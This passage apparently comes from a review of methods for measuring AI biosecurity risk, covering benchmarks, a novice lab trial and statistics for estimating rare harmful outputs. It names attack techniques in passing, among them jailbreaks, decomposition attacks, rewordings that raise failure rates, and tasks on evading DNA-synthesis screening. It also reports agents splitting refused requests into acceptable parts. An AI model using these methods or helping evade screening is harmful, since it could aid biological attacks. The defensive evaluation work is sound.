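| Prompt | The exact wording that testers give the model | 1,010 |

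Ten biosecurity experts commented on the categories and elements and then listed the tasks. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and noted whether it applied to every attacker or only to those with a certain aim or route. They looked for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years. Ackerman and colleagues avoid calling the result a "chain" because attackers can take different routes and return to earlier stages.

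The framework covers biology and operational needs, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. But Ackerman and colleagues removed questions that would apply equally to other kinds of terrorism, keeping them for possible use in other tests. This makes the benchmark more specific, but a developer who used it alone would not test for some of the help a biological attacker might want.

The queries reflect different levels of attacker skill mainly because people with different levels of expertise wrote them. A state weapons programme would ask detailed questions about advanced techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask basic ones. So seven experts and eight people with little biological training, such as graduate students in terrorism studies, wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on each task. The researchers then removed duplicates,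 questions that were easy to answer without AI, and others that didn't fit, leaving 1,361.

Ackerman and colleagues argue for including unskilled attackers because such attackers are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm. The framework therefore covers both the likely attacker and the more capable one, at least in principle. But none of the experts who wrote the queries had worked on a real attack, so their questions for a state programme are a best guess at what its scientists would ask.

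In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe the last step, turning queries into prompts. They collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing them online, from red teaming and from existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates and poor-quality items, they kept only prompts that ordinary web searches couldn't easily answer. A prompt could pass this test because the information was missing from the web, took hours to find or needed further analysis, or because the search returned a wrong answer.

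BSD's filter used weak open-weight models instead of a search engine. An attacker can use both, so a prompt that passes BBG's filter may still be easy for an open-weight model to answer.

### One model's report card

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the benchmark on one open-source model in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. When they used simple methods for getting past refusals, the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen experts in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard, and how likely a user would be to accept them.

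On ten-point scales, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. About 10% scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% scored at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model currently posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

One per cent of 942 is about nine answers. The researchers' argument about unrelated questions implies that the danger depends on whether those nine fit together. They could be parts of nine different tasks or most of what an attacker needs for one. The pilot reports results by category, but not by task or type of attacker, so it doesn't show which is true.

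The grading is also lenient for such a severe harm. The model got an A on the hazard scale, although 5% of its answers, or nearly 50, scored 8 or more. The scale describes an answer at 8 as "probably not safe" and harmful in the hands of some people. The overall risk score also falls when the model refuses more prompts or when raters think a user wouldn't accept the answer. Both adjustments make sense for a casual attacker who gives up easily, but they make less sense for a patient group that would rephrase the question or check the answer elsewhere.

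The researchers' method of combining ratings has a similar weakness. They took the median rating for each answer and discarded ratings far from it, though they say discarding them hardly changed the results. A median already gives little weight to a lone dissenter. This is usually an advantage, but when a threat is rare, the one expert who rates an answer as dangerous may be the only one who knows why it is. Listing the answers on which experts disagreed most would be useful.

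### A scale for how far the system goes

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) criticise BBG for concentrating on tasks. They want a scale that records how far a system moves from refusing towards practical help, and a classification based on the stages of an attack. Their argument for the scale is the stronger one, because a rating of one written answer doesn't capture whether an AI agent went on to plan the next steps and use tools to carry them out. Their criticism of BBG's classification is only partly fair, because its nine categories already run from the decision to seek a weapon to the attack itself.

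Their own classification has ten tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, and 22 techniques for achieving them. It follows the design of MITRE ATT&CK, the cybersecurity catalogue. They score responses on four levels: refusal (0), general education (1), a breakdown into abstract steps (2), and a workflow that someone might be able to carry out (3).

Provatas and colleagues tested two AI agents built for biology and three ordinary chatbots on ten kinds of request. All 20 results for the agents were at level 2 or 3, while 23 of the 30 results for the chatbots were refusals. They suspect that an agent takes a request that a model would refuse and splits it into parts that look acceptable. The system would then be carrying out a decomposition attack on itself, without a cunning user.

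They didn't test that explanation, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The agents and chatbots may differ in their underlying models and instructions as well as in their tools. Both agents and one of the chatbots helped draft the test prompts, and those three systems produced 25 of the 27 results at level 2 or 3. The three systems may have weaker safeguards, but the prompts may also have suited the systems that helped write them.

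A second experiment avoids this problem by running the same model alone and inside an agent. On the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, the model scored 74.6% alone and 78.5% inside the agent. Provatas and colleagues stress that the agent corrected nearly half of the model's errors. But because the score rose by only 3.9 points, the agent must also have missed some questions that the model had answered correctly alone, about 8% of the total. The agent could also search the web, so it may have looked up some of the answers.

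BioVeil MATRIX covers subjects where misuse could cause severe harm, but its threat model assumes an attacker with little biological training and no laboratory. Its experiments therefore don't represent a highly capable attacker.

### Agents on separate steps

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can do a biologist's work, rather than just answer questions about it. Their three tasks are steps on one possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. They recommend building benchmarks from the steps of such a "risk chain", so that the results can together help estimate whether a model could complete all of it. They acknowledge that their own tasks leave other steps untested.

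Eight models attempted each task ten times, and their scores were compared with those of biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 for design, 0.22 for screening and 0.20 for the robot. The best models scored 1.00, 0.78 and 1.00. These scores give partial credit, so 0.78 doesn't mean that the model got past the screening in 78% of its attempts.

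The scores also leave out refusals. Three models refused the screening task every time, and a fourth refused it in at least 90% of cases. Like AISI's results, the scores therefore measure what a model can do once an attacker has got past its refusals.

The comparison with experts probably makes the models look better than they should. Each task required a computer program, and several experts lost points through coding errors. Biologists would normally do some of this work by hand or with dedicated software, and Liu and colleagues say that a fairer test would let people use their usual tools. This matters most for the most dangerous attackers, who may already employ such experts and would gain less from a model than the scores suggest.

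One part of the benchmark was tested in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot programs that assembled DNA correctly in all three trials, with a person reporting error messages back to the model. With only three trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% at the 95% confidence level.

### Why separate steps don't add up to a chain

It is tempting to multiply the success rates of the steps to get the chance of completing the whole chain. The correct formula is slightly different:

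P(whole chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success at step 1) × P(step 3, given success at steps 1 and 2) × …

Separate tests measure how often people or models succeed at step 2 in general, but the formula requires the success rate among those who have completed step 1 and are starting from whatever they produced there.

Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts. If the steps are independent, about 33 attempts succeed at all five. If the same 20 attempts fail at every step, 80 succeed at all five, and if a different 20 fail at each step, none do. Testing each step separately gives the same results in all three cases, so it can't show whether the chance of completing the whole attack is 0%, 33% or 80%.

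Differences between attackers are one reason for such dependence. In another invented example, suppose half of the groups are skilled and complete each of five steps 95% of the time, while the others complete each step 25% of the time. The average for every step is 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives 8%. But 39% of all groups actually complete the chain, including 77% of the skilled groups. Multiplying the averages would therefore greatly underestimate the threat from the skilled groups, which matter most.

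Other kinds of dependence make the chain harder to complete. A test usually gives the model correct materials at the start of each step, while a real attacker has to work with the results of the previous step, including any unnoticed errors. And if an untested step succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole chain can't succeed more often than that, however good the model is at the other steps.

Attackers can sometimes make up for a weak step by retrying it or taking another route. Testers could learn more by having an agent continue from its own earlier output, using harmless stand-ins, than by adding more separate tasks.

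### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says controlled trials are a common way to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers consulted two funders, including the Forum, on the trial's design, but neither had authority over it.

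The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

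Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by about three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above that of the group without AI.

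The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial therefore does not show that the models were no help.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that combined all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

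The trial also gives a real example of the problem with chains. The AI group did better at most of the separate tasks but slightly worse at completing the core sequence. With only nine completions, this could easily be chance, but nobody could have predicted the final result from the separate tasks. Even the core sequence was not a complete workflow, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

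We can learn little about experts from what novices can do with AI. Experts might gain more, because they can reject a model's mistakes and keep the useful parts, while novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Experts might also gain less, because a model can't add much to work they already do well. The trial can't show which effect is stronger, so a developer with separate risk thresholds for novices and experts could use it only for the novice threshold.

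The result might also have been different if participants had used the same models better. They struggled most with a task that involved DNA design, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, from one of the model families available to them, scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench's design task when it worked as an agent with coding tools. The two tasks differ, and a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. Still, the gap suggests that part of the difficulty came from how novices used the models, which would be less of a problem for a skilled group.

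Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their study measured how beginners with only four hours of training in using AI performed with mid-2025 models, which is close to the opposite of a worst case.

### What outsiders can check

All three research teams keep some of their benchmark material secret. Ackerman and colleagues share BBG's list of tasks only with vetted users, and they don't name the model in their pilot because it refused so few requests. Liu and colleagues publish two of ABC-Bench's three prompts and omit the one about screening. Provatas and colleagues publish neither the prompts nor the detailed answers from their ten-category test.

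These precautions are reasonable, but each prevents a different kind of check. Outsiders can't repeat BBG's pilot without knowing which model to use. Readers of BioVeil MATRIX can't judge whether an answer at level 3 was a usable workflow or only looked like one. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a test suite omits a type of attacker, because a suite with no questions from the viewpoint of a state programme looks the same to outsiders as one with hundreds.

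Developers could solve part of this problem by publicly describing the attacker, without revealing the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, written in consultation with 23 experts, for how AI developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. Under its first item, the developer explains the threat model and the capabilities that the test is relevant to. A developer might write, for instance, that a test concerns people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience who want to reproduce a known threat. Readers would then know not to use the result as evidence about experts.

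STREAM also includes items on which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a capability of concern, and whether the developer registered its criteria in advance. OpenAI left both points unclear for gpt-oss. Other items cover how testers chose and graded the questions, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, which safeguards were active, how people performed on the same test, and whether anyone disagreed about the conclusions.

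If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The NRC handles the details of its design basis threat similarly.

The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could follow it perfectly while testing against a weak attacker, though readers could see and criticise that choice. The third party's independence also needs checking. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review, so readers of such a statement should be told who could change or block it.

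## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The laboratory trial with 153 novices had only nine complete successes, too few to tell whether AI had helped. Testers of a well-guarded model may see no failures at all, but they still need to know how often it will fail when millions of people use it, or when one attacker keeps trying for months. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the probability of rare events, and several research teams have recently adapted them to language models.

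### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes m tests in a row is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/m

The 3 in the "rule of three" is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

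The bound is much weaker for the severe attacker, because fewer tests cover that attacker. In the earlier suite of 1,000 prompts, only ten copied a skilled campaign. If all ten attacks had failed, the campaign's true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/m shortcut is slightly too high with so few tests. Even 26% is too low, because the ten prompts were not independent.

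A model with a very low failure rate can still fail in use if it receives enough queries. If a model fails once in a million queries on average and people send it a million queries, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A test of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

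### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information out of each test by using the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. A normal test records only whether the query succeeded, but the elicitation probability also shows how close an unsuccessful query came to working.

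Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries people send, the higher the maximum among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues estimate how quickly it rises:

1. They draw a sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score represents the top 1 in 1,000 queries, and the tenth highest represents the top 1 in 100.
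4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect in real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

If the scores lie on a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75. (Natural logarithms give the same factor.) The forecasts follow by repeated multiplication:

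| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.05 | Forecast |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability from exceeding 1, because the forecast rises more slowly as it approaches 1. A cruder forecast that repeated the tenfold rise between the first two rows would give 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the next three rows, and then 10, which is impossible for a probability.

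The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line in its upper tail. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models' errors fall during training, so the choice is more an educated guess than a proven result. They suggest that future versions check which of the three patterns fits best.

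The forecast is also sensitive to small errors at the top of the sample. In the example, if the top 0.1% had reached 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.006, and if it had reached 0.002, about 0.06. A factor of two either way in one measurement produces a tenfold range in the forecast. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but all ten come from the same sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend on which queries that sample contains.

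The same line can answer different questions about different attackers. A patient attacker can search for the best wording and then repeat it, so the highest elicitation probability matters most. At 0.02, about 150 repetitions would give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. For a large number of casual users who each ask once, the more relevant figure is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer:

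aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, so removing the few worst queries might do little to reduce it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues discarded queries that already contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then used small samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of much larger samples, which stood in for real use. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models.

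They compared their method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
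| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method was clearly better than the baseline, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk, which is better than underestimating it in a safety test.

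Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all the combinations of sample size and deployment size in the main experiment. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% is the better measure of how the method performs in general.

If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is off by three orders of magnitude, but the error might not change a decision about release. It would matter more if billions of people sent queries like those in the test.

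To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, or one key word within it. They could read this directly from the model's internal probabilities. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability that it gives harmful help can be far higher than the probability of that one sentence.

They checked this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 full answers per query and looking for the key word anywhere in them. The average error for the highest elicitation probability fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the small sample instead gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When no test query worked more than half the time but some later query did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

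These results are more encouraging and closer to what a developer would want to know. But the forecasts went only as far as 10,000 queries, and an answer that contains the right word isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. None of the experiments extended a forecast by more than about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require extending it by six, and nobody could check the result without running roughly a billion queries.

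Testers could also use the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many crude attacks or a few good ones. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that writes many attack queries with a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts picked the more effective choice in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The improvement is modest, but testers often face this choice.

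### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of sampling to measure. For a query that works once in 10,000 attempts, testers usually need tens of thousands of answers to estimate the rate with any confidence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much testers can miss by sampling a single answer and offer a way to measure the rate with fewer answers.

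They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer per request, always using the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request in the ordinary, partly random way, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Within 10,000 samples |
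|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five of the 313 requests, and 74% is about 232. Taking more samples can also change how the models rank. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when Angell and colleagues took few samples per request, but to more after about 1,000. A short test might therefore lead a developer to pick the wrong model for a service that attackers could query repeatedly.

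Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have failed at least once, even if the model had never given a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But the same judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless the judge was much less reliable for some models than for others.

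To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model that is similar to the tested one but gives harmful answers much more often. They then give each answer a weight that corrects for the difference between the two models:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the k answers from the second model, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tested model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the second model with probability q(x).

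As a simplified example, suppose the tested model has one possible harmful answer and gives it once in 10,000 attempts, while the second model gives it half the time. In 1,000 answers from the second model, about 500 are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. If testers had drawn the 1,000 answers from the tested model instead, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

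In the experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples, which give imprecise estimates for rare failures. If ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For some requests, the method gave estimates below one in a billion, which 10,000 samples can't confirm.

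The correction can produce a very inaccurate estimate if the second model fails in different ways from the tested one. Suppose the tested model has two possible harmful answers, A and B, and gives each once in 20,000 attempts, so its total failure rate is again 0.0001. The second model gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 attempts. In about 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, B would never appear, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the other 1%, B would appear with a very large weight, and the estimate would be about 50 times the true rate. The average over many runs would be correct, but a tester normally does only one. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a second model that stays close to the tested one.

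They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change how often a model fails. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed the pattern, with 11% of the original wordings producing a harmful answer from Llama within 100 samples, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

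A very low rate for one wording therefore gives little protection against an attacker who tries 25 wordings. Testers need elicitation probabilities for a whole population of queries, and importance sampling and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues complement each other in estimating them. Importance sampling reduces the compute needed for each measurement and covers harmful answers in any wording, while the forecasts extend the measurements to larger numbers of queries.

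Angell and colleagues began combining them. Using 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests, they accurately predicted the highest failure rates among the other 70%. But this was an easy version of the problem. A random split would put rewordings of almost every request in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. The second group was also only a little over twice the size of the first.

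Outside testers will find importance sampling harder to use than the forecasts because it requires access to the model's parameters. To test a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues also tested the method only on single answers from models that don't reason step by step before replying. They explain how to extend the formula to whole conversations, but testers would then need a simulated user who responds to each answer. To estimate the risk from a skilled attacker, testers would need a simulation of that attacker, and would face the same specification problem as in the earlier cases.

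### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the unwanted behaviour to build and adjust their second model, but these are hard to find when the behaviour is extremely rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026) described a version of importance sampling that doesn't need these examples. They tested it on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

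An estimate of that size is difficult to check. Yang and colleagues would have needed about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by ordinary sampling. They therefore chose mostly artificial events, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in a short text. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including those it doesn't choose. They could calculate how often the target word would appear by adding up its probabilities at each step of many texts, without waiting for the model to produce it.

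The target was to get within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs. For a group of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples on average, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the computation needed to train the second model first, the method was more than 800 times as efficient on average for events in this range. For a typical event rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made with only 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

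The method's advantage was smaller for more complicated events. For events in which three given words appeared in any order, it was at best 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. For the most common of these events, which happened in about 0.7% of texts, ordinary sampling was more than 100 times as efficient as the method. Testers would therefore have no reason to use it for common failures.

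It is unknown whether the method works for misuse. Yang and colleagues used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Harmful answers can also take many more forms than the appearance of one word. Yang and colleagues warn that they can't prove from the observed weights that the second model covers ways of failing that never appeared in the sample. If the search misses one, the estimate may be far too low even if it looks stable.

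Another method estimates risk across many prompts and takes only one answer to each, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often prompts from a defined population produce very long or repetitive answers. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models, in some cases with as few as 200 queries.

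The testers estimate the probability of the rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of the prompts produce answers above a first length threshold. The testers generate new prompts that also pass it, and find that 10% of these pass a second, higher threshold. If 10% of a new group that passes the second threshold also pass a third, and 20% of a new group that passes the third reach the final one, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They can multiply the rates because they measured each one among prompts that had passed the previous stage. Separate tests of the steps in a biological attack don't measure each step's success rate among attempts that completed the previous steps.

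This method works well for answer length, because testers can see whether an answer is getting closer to the threshold. It would be harder to apply to misuse, since two refusals can look identical even if one prompt came much closer to working. The prompts are also artificial, because a mathematical procedure assembles them from word fragments. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities varied considerably with the prompt population. They describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

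### Strategies missing from the sample

To estimate how often a model will fail in real use, a developer has to draw test queries that resemble the ones people will send later. Jones and colleagues assume that the two sets come from the same population and differ only in number. They say they did not study changes in the kind of query, although attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

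The forecasts can fail even when that assumption is true. Suppose most queries follow the pattern in the worked example, but 1 in 50,000 uses a skilled strategy that succeeds 60% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have only a 2% chance of including the skilled strategy, so the testers would almost certainly fit their line to the ordinary queries and forecast a maximum of 0.02 for 100,000 queries. But 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of including the skilled strategy at least once, and the true maximum would then be 0.6. The testers could not predict this from the ten highest scores in their test, because those scores would all come from ordinary queries.

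A larger sample would solve that problem, at least in principle, but it wouldn't help with a strategy that nobody has used yet. A forecast based on direct requests can estimate how much better the best of a million direct requests will work than the best of a thousand, but not how well other strategies will work. In the BSD benchmark, for example, decomposition worked far better on GPT-5 than direct requests did, and extrapolating from the direct requests wouldn't have predicted this.

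Decomposition also exposes a problem with the definition of failure. Jones et al. and Angell et al. both count a failure when a single answer is harmful, but an attacker who uses decomposition may get everything they need without receiving one such answer. The attack could then succeed even if testers correctly estimated a failure rate close to zero. To estimate the risk from this attacker, testers would have to treat the whole campaign as one trial and judge the combined result. Each trial would require far more resources, so testers would have fewer trials to extrapolate from.

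Testers can use these methods better by drawing a separate sample for each strategy they know about. A sample of 1,000 decomposition attempts would provide ten high scores for decomposition rather than for ordinary requests. The resulting forecast would apply if many attackers used the strategy or one attacker repeated it. It wouldn't include how likely anyone is to try it or how much harm would follow, so a developer would still have to combine it with a judgement of severity.

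Testers still need people or programs to search for new attack strategies to include in these samples. Jones and colleagues point out that searching can turn up failures so rare that they would never occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A successful search proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Once a red team has found a new strategy, though, testers can sample variations of it and estimate how often they work.

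Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecasts while people are using the model. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability observed so far and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. New strategies would enter the sample soon after attackers began to use them. The updated forecasts could give useful warning of a strategy that spreads gradually, but they would come too late for a campaign that causes its damage on the first attempt.

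## Organising one suite to cover both kinds of attacker

Forecasts of rare failures need a separate sample for each attack strategy, so testers first have to decide which strategies to sample and which attackers would use them. If they decide after seeing the results, they may report, even unintentionally, only on the attackers the model withstood. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, offers a standard way to describe attackers and argues that developers should settle that description before testing.

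### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides an attacker's means into six attributes, with 29 tiers in all:

| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Uses existing chatbots; runs own models; builds tools around models; alters a model's parameters; invents new methods |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None; knows the concepts; has some specific expertise; works independently; has mastered the field |
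| Organisation | One to four people; 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with set roles; 30–100 under central command; an institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available; restricted or institutional; own purpose-built facilities; large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

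A profile takes one tier, or a range of tiers, from each row. Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 2001 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The time tiers draw on how long terrorists spent planning and how long hackers stayed in a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

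The evidence is therefore strongest for common attackers and weakest for severe ones. The top tiers also have no upper limit, so a sect with $69 million and a state with billions fall in the same tier. A developer should write down actual figures as well as the tier for the most dangerous attacker.

Zhang works through two attacker profiles. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with little money and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and good technical skills who know little about their target and want a quick profit. These attackers need different tests, even though both could be called "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the field, so testers should use people with real expertise to find out whether the model helps with planning. For the criminals, testers should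 find out whether the model fills gaps in knowledge over several sessions.

Even these examples don't fit the tiers perfectly. Zhang places the researcher in the tier for people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the tier below. Two evaluators could easily classify the same attacker differently, and Zhang reports no test of how often they would agree. The taxonomy also covers attackers' means but not their aims, so testers have to describe the intended harm separately.

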